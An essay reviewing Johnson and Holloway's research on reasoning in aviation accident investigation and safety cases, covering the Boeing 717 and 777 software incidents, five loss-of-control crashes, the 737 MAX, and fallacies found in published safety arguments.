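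An argument from ignorance takes the lack of evidence against a claim as proof of it. The ATSB did not describe how the manufacturer of the Boeing 717 controller had analyzed its requirements. That omission is not evidence that the analysis was good or bad, so a reader who inferred that poor analysis kept the controller from reporting faults more prominently would be arguing from ignorance.

Johnson and Holloway's example of a sweeping generalization is the claim that requirements failures cause 90% of all accidents. People who repeat it because an expert said it, without asking what evidence the expert had, are also making a fallacious appeal to authority. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin included a version of the claim in his analysis of Ariane 5, the European rocket lost on its first flight in 1996. The rocket used software written for its predecessor, Ariane 4, that depended on a certain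 value staying within a set range. Nobody had carried this condition over into the requirements for Ariane 5, and the new rocket's normal behaviour violated it. Ladkin called this a requirements error and added that over 90% of failures in safety-critical systems were of the same kind, according to a study by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory "that has become folklore". His explanation of the accident does not depend on that figure, and he warns readers about it by calling the study folklore.

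The last error is to claim that a favoured technique would have prevented an accident, which is often a result of technology bias. The claim is counterfactual because nobody had used the technique, so no record of events can directly confirm it. Johnson and Holloway discuss a study in which Hansen and Gullesen used UML, a standard notation for software design, to find faults they had deliberately put into a two-channel system. The study showed that the method can detect such faults, but not that engineers who had no idea what to look for would have found the ones that stopped the Boeing 717's engine. A fairer test would give the original specification to engineers who had not heard of the accident, and count their false alarms as well as their successes.

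Johnson and Holloway accuse researchers and official investigators of hindsight bias and suggest that fallacies often support the findings of investigations. However, their examples come from researchers or are inferences that a reader might draw. The ATSB did not blame requirements for the Boeing 717 shutdown, and Johnson and Holloway name nobody who did. They constructed that interpretation themselves to criticize it. The evidence of fallacies in official reports comes from Johnson's earlier solo work, including his criticism of the report on the dredger fire.

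### Defining a cause

Counterfactual claims are hard to avoid, because many definitions of "cause" depend on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that, on the basic counterfactual account, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Ladkin quotes a definition of this kind from a US Air Force instruction on safety investigations. In 2003, Johnson and Holloway surveyed how logics for analysing mishaps treat causation.

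As a definition of a cause, the counterfactual test is both too narrow and too broad. Suppose that either of two cracked joints was enough to disable channel B. Mending just one would not have saved the channel, so neither crack would count as a cause. But the Boeing 717's engine could not have shut down in the climb if the aircraft had stayed on the ground, so the take-off would count as a cause. Investigators therefore need some further reason for choosing the cracks and leaving out the take-off, as does anyone who applies the test to an events and causal factors diagram.

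### Mapping the argument in a report

Events and causal factors diagrams show what happened, but not why investigators drew a particular conclusion from it. Johnson had already devised diagrams to show that reasoning. In *A Technique for Showing Causal Arguments in Accident Reports* (2005), he and Holloway tried a simpler notation on the Omaha school bus accident. They split the statement of probable cause and the dissenting opinion into separate propositions, then linked the NTSB's findings to each one, using a plus sign for support and a minus sign for findings that weakened it. More detailed diagrams connected the findings to passages of analysis, with page numbers.

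The NTSB majority found that the probable cause was the Nebraska Department of Roads' failure to correct the hazards in the work zone. The vice chairman, Rosenker, accepted all 22 findings but thought the primary cause was the driver's inability to stay in his lane. In Johnson and Holloway's diagrams, ten findings support the majority's view and eight support Rosenker's, with five appearing on both lists. One of the five is that the narrow lanes left the driver little room for error, which could be evidence that the road was at fault or help explain the driver's mistake. The two sides disagreed about how important the facts were, and Rosenker gave more weight to the many vehicles that had passed through the work zone safely.

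The plus and minus signs cannot settle that dispute because they do not show how strong each finding is. Johnson and Holloway thought the diagrams favoured the majority, but admitted that any other result would have been remarkable, since their only source was the official report. They also said that the placement of findings was subjective and that they were not satisfied with the notation. The technique is still useful for locating a disagreement, and it could expose a conclusion that no finding supports.

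### The Boeing 777 upset near Perth

On August 1, 2005, a Boeing 777 was climbing out of Perth for Kuala Lumpur when its instruments warned that it was flying too slowly and too fast at the same time. The nose pitched up to almost 18 degrees, and the aircraft climbed from about 36,600 feet to 41,500 feet while its airspeed fell from 271 to 158 knots. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and flew back to Perth by hand. Johnson and Holloway use the incident in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* (2007) as an example of fault masking, in which backup components take over from a failed one and so hide the failure from the crew or maintenance staff.

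The fault was in a unit that used six accelerometers to measure the aircraft's motion. The ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) gives the sequence:

- In December 1998 the manufacturer released version 4 of the unit's software. All versions contained an error in how the software chose which sensors to use, but other functions in version 3 had suppressed it. Version 4 changed those functions to make repairs easier, which exposed the error again.
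- On June 13, 2001, accelerometer 5 failed and began to give falsely high readings. The software stopped using it and recorded a maintenance message.
- A processor failed in November 2004 and a gyroscope in May 2005. Neither failure produced a new kind of message.
- On August 1, 2005, accelerometer 6 failed. The software excluded it but began using accelerometer 5 again, and about a second later the upset began.

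The aircraft's electrical system had restarted many times in those four years. After a restart, the faulty part of the software no longer recognized that accelerometer 5 had failed. The maintenance computer still held a record of the failure, but the unit did not read it at startup. The unit's navigation figures, which also depend on acceleration, remained correct throughout the flight, so the ATSB inferred that good data was available inside the unit while it sent bad data to the flight controls.

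The failure was hidden more from the crew than from the maintenance staff, who could read the message on a terminal on the ground but did not have to act on it. Boeing told the ATSB that operators decided whether to replace a unit with this message "on an economic basis, not a safety basis". Replacement became compulsory only after a further failure triggered a cockpit warning, and the operator then had three days to do it. The unit had built-in spare components so that airlines could postpone repairs. Johnson and Holloway accept the benefits of this design, including fewer distractions for the crew, but they warn that an aircraft can lose its redundancy without the crew knowing.

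Boeing gave pilots of its other aircraft a checklist for unreliable airspeed but left it out for the 777 because the unit's design was supposed to prevent the problem. A different cockpit message would have directed the crew to a table for flying without reliable airspeed, but this failure did not trigger it. The pilot tried to disconnect the automatic throttle but left its arming switches on, so it could reactivate itself, and it increased thrust in response to false low-speed readings. Johnson and Holloway treat this as a mistake made under stress. The manual may have contributed, since Boeing later clarified how disconnecting the throttle differs from disarming it. Boeing also added the missing checklist in December 2006.

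A safeguard that Boeing had once thought unnecessary made the upset less severe. The primary flight computer compared the faulty unit's acceleration figures with those from a backup unit and moderated extreme values. Boeing kept this function even though analysis and tests during development had indicated that such values could not occur. Johnson and Holloway place the function in the faulty unit's own software, whereas the ATSB places it in the flight computer. Johnson and Holloway conclude that designers may underestimate the value of their own defences.

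### Testing against the requirements

The unit's software had passed certification. Johnson and Holloway say that it complied with DO-178B, guidelines that regulators accept as a way to show that aircraft software is fit for approval. According to the ATSB, the developers had followed the earlier DO-178A and changes then being made for DO-178B. DO-178B concentrates on how developers work and calls for tests of the finished code against the requirements. None of the certification tests reproduced the sequence behind the upset: an accelerometer that failed with a high reading, a restart, and then a second accelerometer failure while the first still read high. The original requirements had not included that combination.

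The combination was unusual, which makes the omission easier to understand. Most failed accelerometers read zero, and although the manufacturer found four other cases in which two accelerometers had failed in one of these units, none had led to reports of false output. Johnson and Holloway assume that tests chosen according to risk would probably have missed the problem. Yet the test was simple once someone thought of it. For version 8 of the software, the manufacturer made several components fail and then restarted the unit. In the meantime, the US regulator had ordered airlines to go back to version 3.

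This incident can be read as a requirements failure. The requirements left out a dangerous combination of faults, and so did the tests. Johnson and Holloway themselves recommend that developers consider multiple faults when writing requirements for such systems. Their 2007 paper does not reconcile this recommendation, which is close to Leveson's position, with their warnings from 2006.

But the software was also supposed to use data only from working sensors, and it broke that rule. The upset can therefore be classed as a programming error, because the code broke the general rule, or as an omission from the specification, because the detailed requirements did not cover the case. Johnson and Holloway describe it both ways, writing at one point that the programmers had implemented a requirement wrongly. Their difficulty in classifying it supports their 2006 point that it is hard to assign a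 failure to one stage of development. It also means that the Boeing 777 incident cannot count as evidence that people blame requirements too often.

Two incidents also cannot show how common either pattern is. Johnson and Holloway call the Boeing 717 case typical of a much larger class, but the only other example they name is Ariane 5. They say Ariane 5 involved a very similar interaction between requirements and hardware, although Ladkin's account of that accident includes no broken component. A later case only partly resembles the Boeing 777 upset. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes how, in October 2008, an inertial unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 began sending false data and the flight computers responded by pitching the aircraft down. This case is further evidence that flight computers can act on bad data from such a unit, but not that a long-hidden failure is often the reason.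 To estimate how often fault masking leads to trouble, researchers would also need maintenance records from the many aircraft that fly without incident despite a failed component.

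## What five crashes imply for building a safety case

Investigators work backwards from a failure, whereas engineers designing a new flight control system must argue that it is safe before it carries passengers. A safety case sets out that argument in layers, starting with a top goal such as landing an aircraft safely with a jammed elevator. The smaller goals below it are to detect the jam, work out how far the elevator can still move, and land the aircraft with that movement. Engineers support each smaller goal with evidence, such as simulator trials and sensor tests, and explain why meeting all of them is enough to meet the top goal. If the system can't detect the jam, successful simulated landings don't show that the aircraft can land safely, because they assume the jam has been detected.

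In 2008 Holloway and Johnson considered what a safety case should contain for the advanced controls NASA was researching to keep an aircraft safe after an upset or a sensor or actuator failure. They examined five US crashes in which pilots had lost control, picking them because they were among the worst of the previous two decades. They treated the NTSB's reports as fully authoritative, although Johnson had earlier criticized the reasoning in other agencies' reports.

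### The five crashes

- United Airlines flight 232, Sioux City, 1989. A disk in the DC-10's tail engine broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems, so the crew could steer only by varying the thrust of the two wing engines. Holloway and Johnson use the finding that the aircraft was marginally flyable but that "a safe landing was virtually impossible".
- USAir flight 427, near Pittsburgh, 1994. A valve jammed and the Boeing 737's rudder swung to its limit, most likely in the opposite direction to the pilots' command. All 132 people aboard died. The NTSB found that the pilots reacted in time but could not have been expected to diagnose the fault and devise a recovery, although later training showed that recovery was possible in most flight conditions.
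- Alaska Airlines flight 261, off California, 2000. The threads of a nut in the mechanism that moves the horizontal stabilizer wore away because the airline had not lubricated it enough, and all 88 people aboard died. The relevant findings are that neither the pilots nor the maintenance staff they consulted could tell why the stabilizer had jammed, and that pilots without clear guidance may make such a fault worse by experimenting.
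- American Airlines flight 587, New York, 2001. After the Airbus A300 met turbulence from a Boeing 747, the first officer's rudder inputs put about twice the certified limit load on the tail fin, which broke off. The crash killed 265 people, five of them on the ground. The NTSB found that the rudder controls were unusually sensitive and that many pilots misunderstood how far the structure was protected against large control movements.
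- Air Midwest flight 5481, Charlotte, 2003. Incorrect rigging had cut the elevator's nose-down travel to about half of what the manufacturer specified, and the aircraft's centre of gravity was too far back. All 21 people aboard died. The NTSB found that the rigging fault was not conspicuous to the crew, and that the two problems together made the aircraft's pitch uncontrollable.

### What the control system must know

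Holloway and Johnson's first principle is that a control system must have accurate and timely information about the condition of the aircraft. They think all five crashes support it, but rely most on Alaska 261 and Air Midwest 5481, where the pilots did not know about the underlying fault until it was too late.

The two cases differ in what better information could have achieved. Holloway and Johnson doubt that even a highly adaptive system could have recovered Alaska 261 once the stabilizer had failed completely. A warning would have had to come earlier, while a nut was wearing down, and that calls for inspecting the nut or fitting it with a sensor more than for advanced control software. Air Midwest 5481 is the better example because both faults existed before take-off. Holloway and Johnson suggest that a sufficiently advanced system might have prevented the crash if it had data on the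 elevator's travel and the centre of gravity. But a simple warning at the gate could also have prevented it, so the crash is clearer evidence for better information than for advanced control.

The Boeing 777 upset near Perth would have been a stronger reason to insist on accurate information than any of the five crashes, because it involved a control system that acted on false data and they did not.

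### What pilots must know

The second principle is that pilots must receive enough information to understand what the control system can do. The evidence for it is the crash of American 587, which shows that pilots need to know the system's limits as much as its capabilities. The rudder pedals moved from right to left and back twice in six and a half seconds, at a speed where many pilots wrongly believed they could not break the aircraft. Holloway and Johnson mention limitations in their discussion, but their wording of the principle covers only capabilities, so a safety case could satisfy it and still omit the warning that A300 pilots needed.

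Holloway and Johnson infer that the first officer would probably have acted differently if he had understood the system better, and that the fin would then most probably have held. They had criticized this kind of counterfactual claim two years earlier. Here they hedge the claim and are not promoting a technique of their own, but they do not discuss other explanations for the first officer's behaviour.

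According to the FAA's *AA587 findings* (2022), the NTSB concluded that the first officer of American Airlines Flight 587 tended to overreact to wake turbulence. It also concluded that American's training encouraged pilots to use the rudder to help control roll, and that one simulator exercise could have given him an exaggerated idea of the effects of wake turbulence. Plane & Pilot's *Pedal To The Metal* cites a captain who said he had seen him use the rudder very aggressively after meeting wake turbulence in 1997. The first officer took the training in March of that year, so the captain's account does not establish whether the habit began before or after the course.

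If the habit came first, a better description of the rudder system might not have changed what he did in a few seconds of alarm. Other testimony supports Holloway and Johnson. An American Airlines official said he doubted that any pilot before the accident would have expected full rudder at 250 knots from about 1¼ inches of pedal movement and 10 pounds of pressure more than it took to start the pedal moving. Pilots lacked important information, but supplying it might not have saved this flight. A safety case that relies on the second principle would therefore need evidence of how pilots behave after training, as well as the text of the manual.

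### A good pilot as the benchmark

Holloway and Johnson's third principle is that an advanced system must perform at least as safely as a good pilot would. Their example is United 232, where they argue that the crew's skill led directly to the survival of more than 60% of the people aboard. A system that did worse, and stopped the crew from doing better, would not be an improvement.

However, the crew's result is a poor benchmark. The NTSB's 1990 report describes trials in which DC-10 pilots flew a simulator programmed to behave like the damaged aircraft. They could control the speed, touchdown point, direction, attitude or rate of descent separately, but controlling them all at once was virtually impossible. The Board concluded that training for such a landing would not help, and that the crew had "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations". By that account, a good pilot would usually have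 done worse. One landing is also too few to show how much of the result came from luck. A usable benchmark would need the results of many crews in the same emergency, including cases where everyone aboard died.

The benchmark may also be too low, because a computer can do some things that pilots can't. On August 29, 1995, the test pilot Gordon Fullerton landed an MD-11 at a NASA research centre using engine thrust alone, which NASA describes as a first for a transport aircraft. *Development and Flight Test of an Augmented Thrust-Only Flight Control System* (Burcham, Maine and colleagues, 1996) describes the system he used. Its software raised the thrust to climb, lowered it to descend, and varied it between the engines to turn. The test was planned, and the aircraft didn't have the damage that United 232 had suffered. Still, if such a system can land reliably, it would be wrong to accept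 another that only matched the result of United 232's crew.

USAir 427 is a harder case because its pilots did not recover. Holloway and Johnson say that an advanced system should do at least as well as pilots who know the procedures that others developed after the crash. The standard for a good pilot therefore depends on when the pilot was trained. A system that matched the pilots of 1994 would have failed in the same emergency, but one that matched pilots with the later training would usually have recovered.

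It is also unclear whether the system must match a good pilot in every emergency or only overall. Suppose pilots lose ten aircraft over some period, and a new system would prevent eight of those losses but cause one that a good pilot would have avoided. Total losses would fall from ten to three. In their argument about United 232, Holloway and Johnson compare performance in a single emergency, and by that standard the new system fails, even though it is a large improvement overall.

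All three principles depend on a sample that Holloway and Johnson selected for severity. They acknowledge that the more numerous flights in which crews avoided or recovered from a loss of control might provide further insights. Those flights matter most for the third principle, because a good pilot's successes seldom appear among the worst crashes. They also matter for the other two, because if crews often cope when information is missing, its absence in five disasters is weak evidence of how much difference it makes.

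Holloway and Johnson say their discussion does not conclusively establish that the principles apply, but should at least stimulate thought. They add that researchers still need to develop ways to check whether a particular system satisfies the principles. The principles are a reasonable list of things to consider, but an engineer could not yet use them as a pass-or-fail test for a design.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

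Two later crashes can be used to test the principles, although Holloway and Johnson did not do this themselves. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs with a software function called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

Indonesia's transport safety committee published its final report on the Lion Air crash in 2019. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the wing met the air, and the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft gave false readings because of a calibration error during an earlier repair, which breaks the first principle. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, contrary to the second. The third applies because MCAS had performed less safely than good pilots. The day before the crash, a different crew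 met the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely.

The Ethiopian crash shows a limit of the second principle. Information about a system does not help enough if the pilots lack the time or strength to act on it. After the Lion Air accident, Boeing told airlines how to respond to the fault. Ethiopia's preliminary report indicates that the crew of flight 302 switched off the electric trim but could not then move the stabilizer by hand.

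The principles fit these crashes well, but such a fit is easy to find in hindsight. Boeing would have said that it had considered sensor failures and the pilots' response. To detect the problem in advance, a reviewer would have had to challenge particular assumptions about both, and could have learned from the principles only where to look for them.

### Knowing that a system is safe

After 2008 Holloway and Johnson turned from what a safety case should contain to how anyone could know its conclusion was true. *Towards a Comprehensive Consideration of Epistemic Questions in Software System Safety* (2009) begins with the difference between a system that is safe and one that people think is safe. Holloway and Johnson take "safe" to mean acceptably free from accidents, and "know" to require confidence at least beyond a reasonable doubt. They compare safety experts to a jury that tries to decide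 a defendant's guilt without first asking whether he was at the scene or had the means to commit the crime. They suggest that experts might agree more if they settled the smaller questions first.

A second paper in 2010 refined the list to 21 questions. Holloway and Johnson, in *Reducing Our Ignorance* (2011), set them out in five groups, with no order of priority:

| Systems | Questions | Example |
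|---|---|---|
| Existing, with or without an accident | 6 | How do changes affect safety? |
| Existing, after an accident | 3 | How do investigators know all relevant factors have been found? |
| Replacements for existing systems | 2 | What does "at least as safe as" mean? |
| Truly new | 3 | How will novel technologies affect safety? |
| Replacements and truly new systems | 7 | How is the sufficiency of safety requirements assured? |

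The 2011 paper examines three of the questions. One of them, what "at least as safe as" means, matters directly for the comparison with a good pilot. If a replacement uses identical components in an identical arrangement, for the same job in the same conditions, engineers can be very confident that it will be as safe as the original. If it has new technology, new software functions and a different interface, and must cost much less to run, the old system is only one consideration in deciding how safe the new one should be. An advanced control system that takes over tasks from a pilot is much closer to the second case.

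Most replacements fall somewhere between. Holloway and Johnson report, from conversations with practitioners, that the best current practice is to compare hazards. The new system passes if it eliminates or controls every hazard the old one did and adds none that its designers have not adequately dealt with. A comparison of the two systems alone can miss changes in how people use them. Anti-lock brakes, for example, seem to pass easily because they do everything ordinary brakes do and also stop the wheels from locking. But some researchers have argued that drivers who trust these brakes brake later and harder, which may offset part of the added safety. Under this method, the hypothetical control system that cut losses from ten to three would fail unless its designers could remove the one new kind of accident.

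The second question is how much confidence people should have in a system because it meets a standard. Holloway and Johnson say that for any given standard, one respected expert will probably answer "none at all" and another "beyond a reasonable doubt". Experts disagree about whether a standard should control how developers work, set objectives for the software, or demand an argument specific to each system. Companies also have legal and business reasons to keep the way they comply secret. Holloway and Johnson want studies of how well existing standards have worked in practice, and credible evidence before any new standard.

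That evidence was still missing several years later. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway report on a 2014 workshop about how to test software safety standards. They argue that aviation software's excellent record does not show that the standards are responsible, since careful developers might produce safe software without them. Accidents may also be too rare to reveal a difference between two standards. At the workshop, Holloway and Johnson proposed investigating whether safety assessors have the skills and education to judge the arguments that some standards require. If they don't, a regulator may approve a bad safety case as readily as a good one.

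The third question concerns the information available to accident investigators. When an Air France aircraft crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, investigators had little prospect of finding the causes until they recovered the flight recorders in May 2011. There was no agreement on what software systems should record. Investigators of the Boeing 777 upset had enough data to reconstruct what the software did, but Holloway and Johnson could not establish whether that data would have survived if the aircraft had been destroyed. The worst software accidents may leave the least evidence about the software, which limits the lessons that safety engineers can take from accident reports and use in a safety case.

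Work on these questions continued at Langley, where Chen, an intern from the University of Oxford, wrote *Detangling Safety Knowledge with Contextualism* (2025) with support from Holloway.

### Fallacies in safety cases

Even with good information, a safety case can fail because its evidence does not support its claims. Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and a colleague looked for this problem in three published cases in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006). Two of the four separately reviewed each case: a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, a preliminary study of air traffic control across all of European airspace, and a proposed store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay.

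They agreed on 29 fallacies in the first case, 14 in the second and two in the third. One claim in the first was that there was enough evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid. Three of the four supporting premises were only that someone had specified various parts of the training, which does not show that the design was good. The argument in the whole-airspace study was that European airspace would be safe because each region was, but it left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft to the next region.

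Each reviewer often missed fallacies that the other noticed. Going by the published totals, both had independently marked only four of the 29 fallacies in the first case and four of the 14 in the second. This was partly because one reviewer stopped marking an error that kept recurring. Even so, a single reviewer would have missed many of the fallacies, which supports Holloway and Johnson's later concern about assessors' skills. Three cases, two of them preliminary, are too few to show how common such fallacies are.

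Greenwell and colleagues compiled a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers, in eight groups, including circular reasoning, misuse of statistics and omission of key evidence. They planned controlled trials to test whether the list made reviewers more accurate. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues later worked on detecting such errors by computer in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2016), because manual reviews need expensive expertise.

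Greenwell and colleagues left wishful thinking off the list because they thought it very unlikely to appear explicitly in a safety argument. Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the Nimrod loss, which Holloway and Johnson cite in 2011, shows how it can do harm without being stated. He reported that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers. The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for some thirty years. When the contractor, BAE Systems, handed over its work, about 40% of the hazards were still open and 30% were unclassified.

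Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. This counterfactual claim has firmer support than the one about American 587. Fuel near a very hot air duct created the hazard. Engineers could inspect that arrangement, and the safety case was meant to find such hazards.
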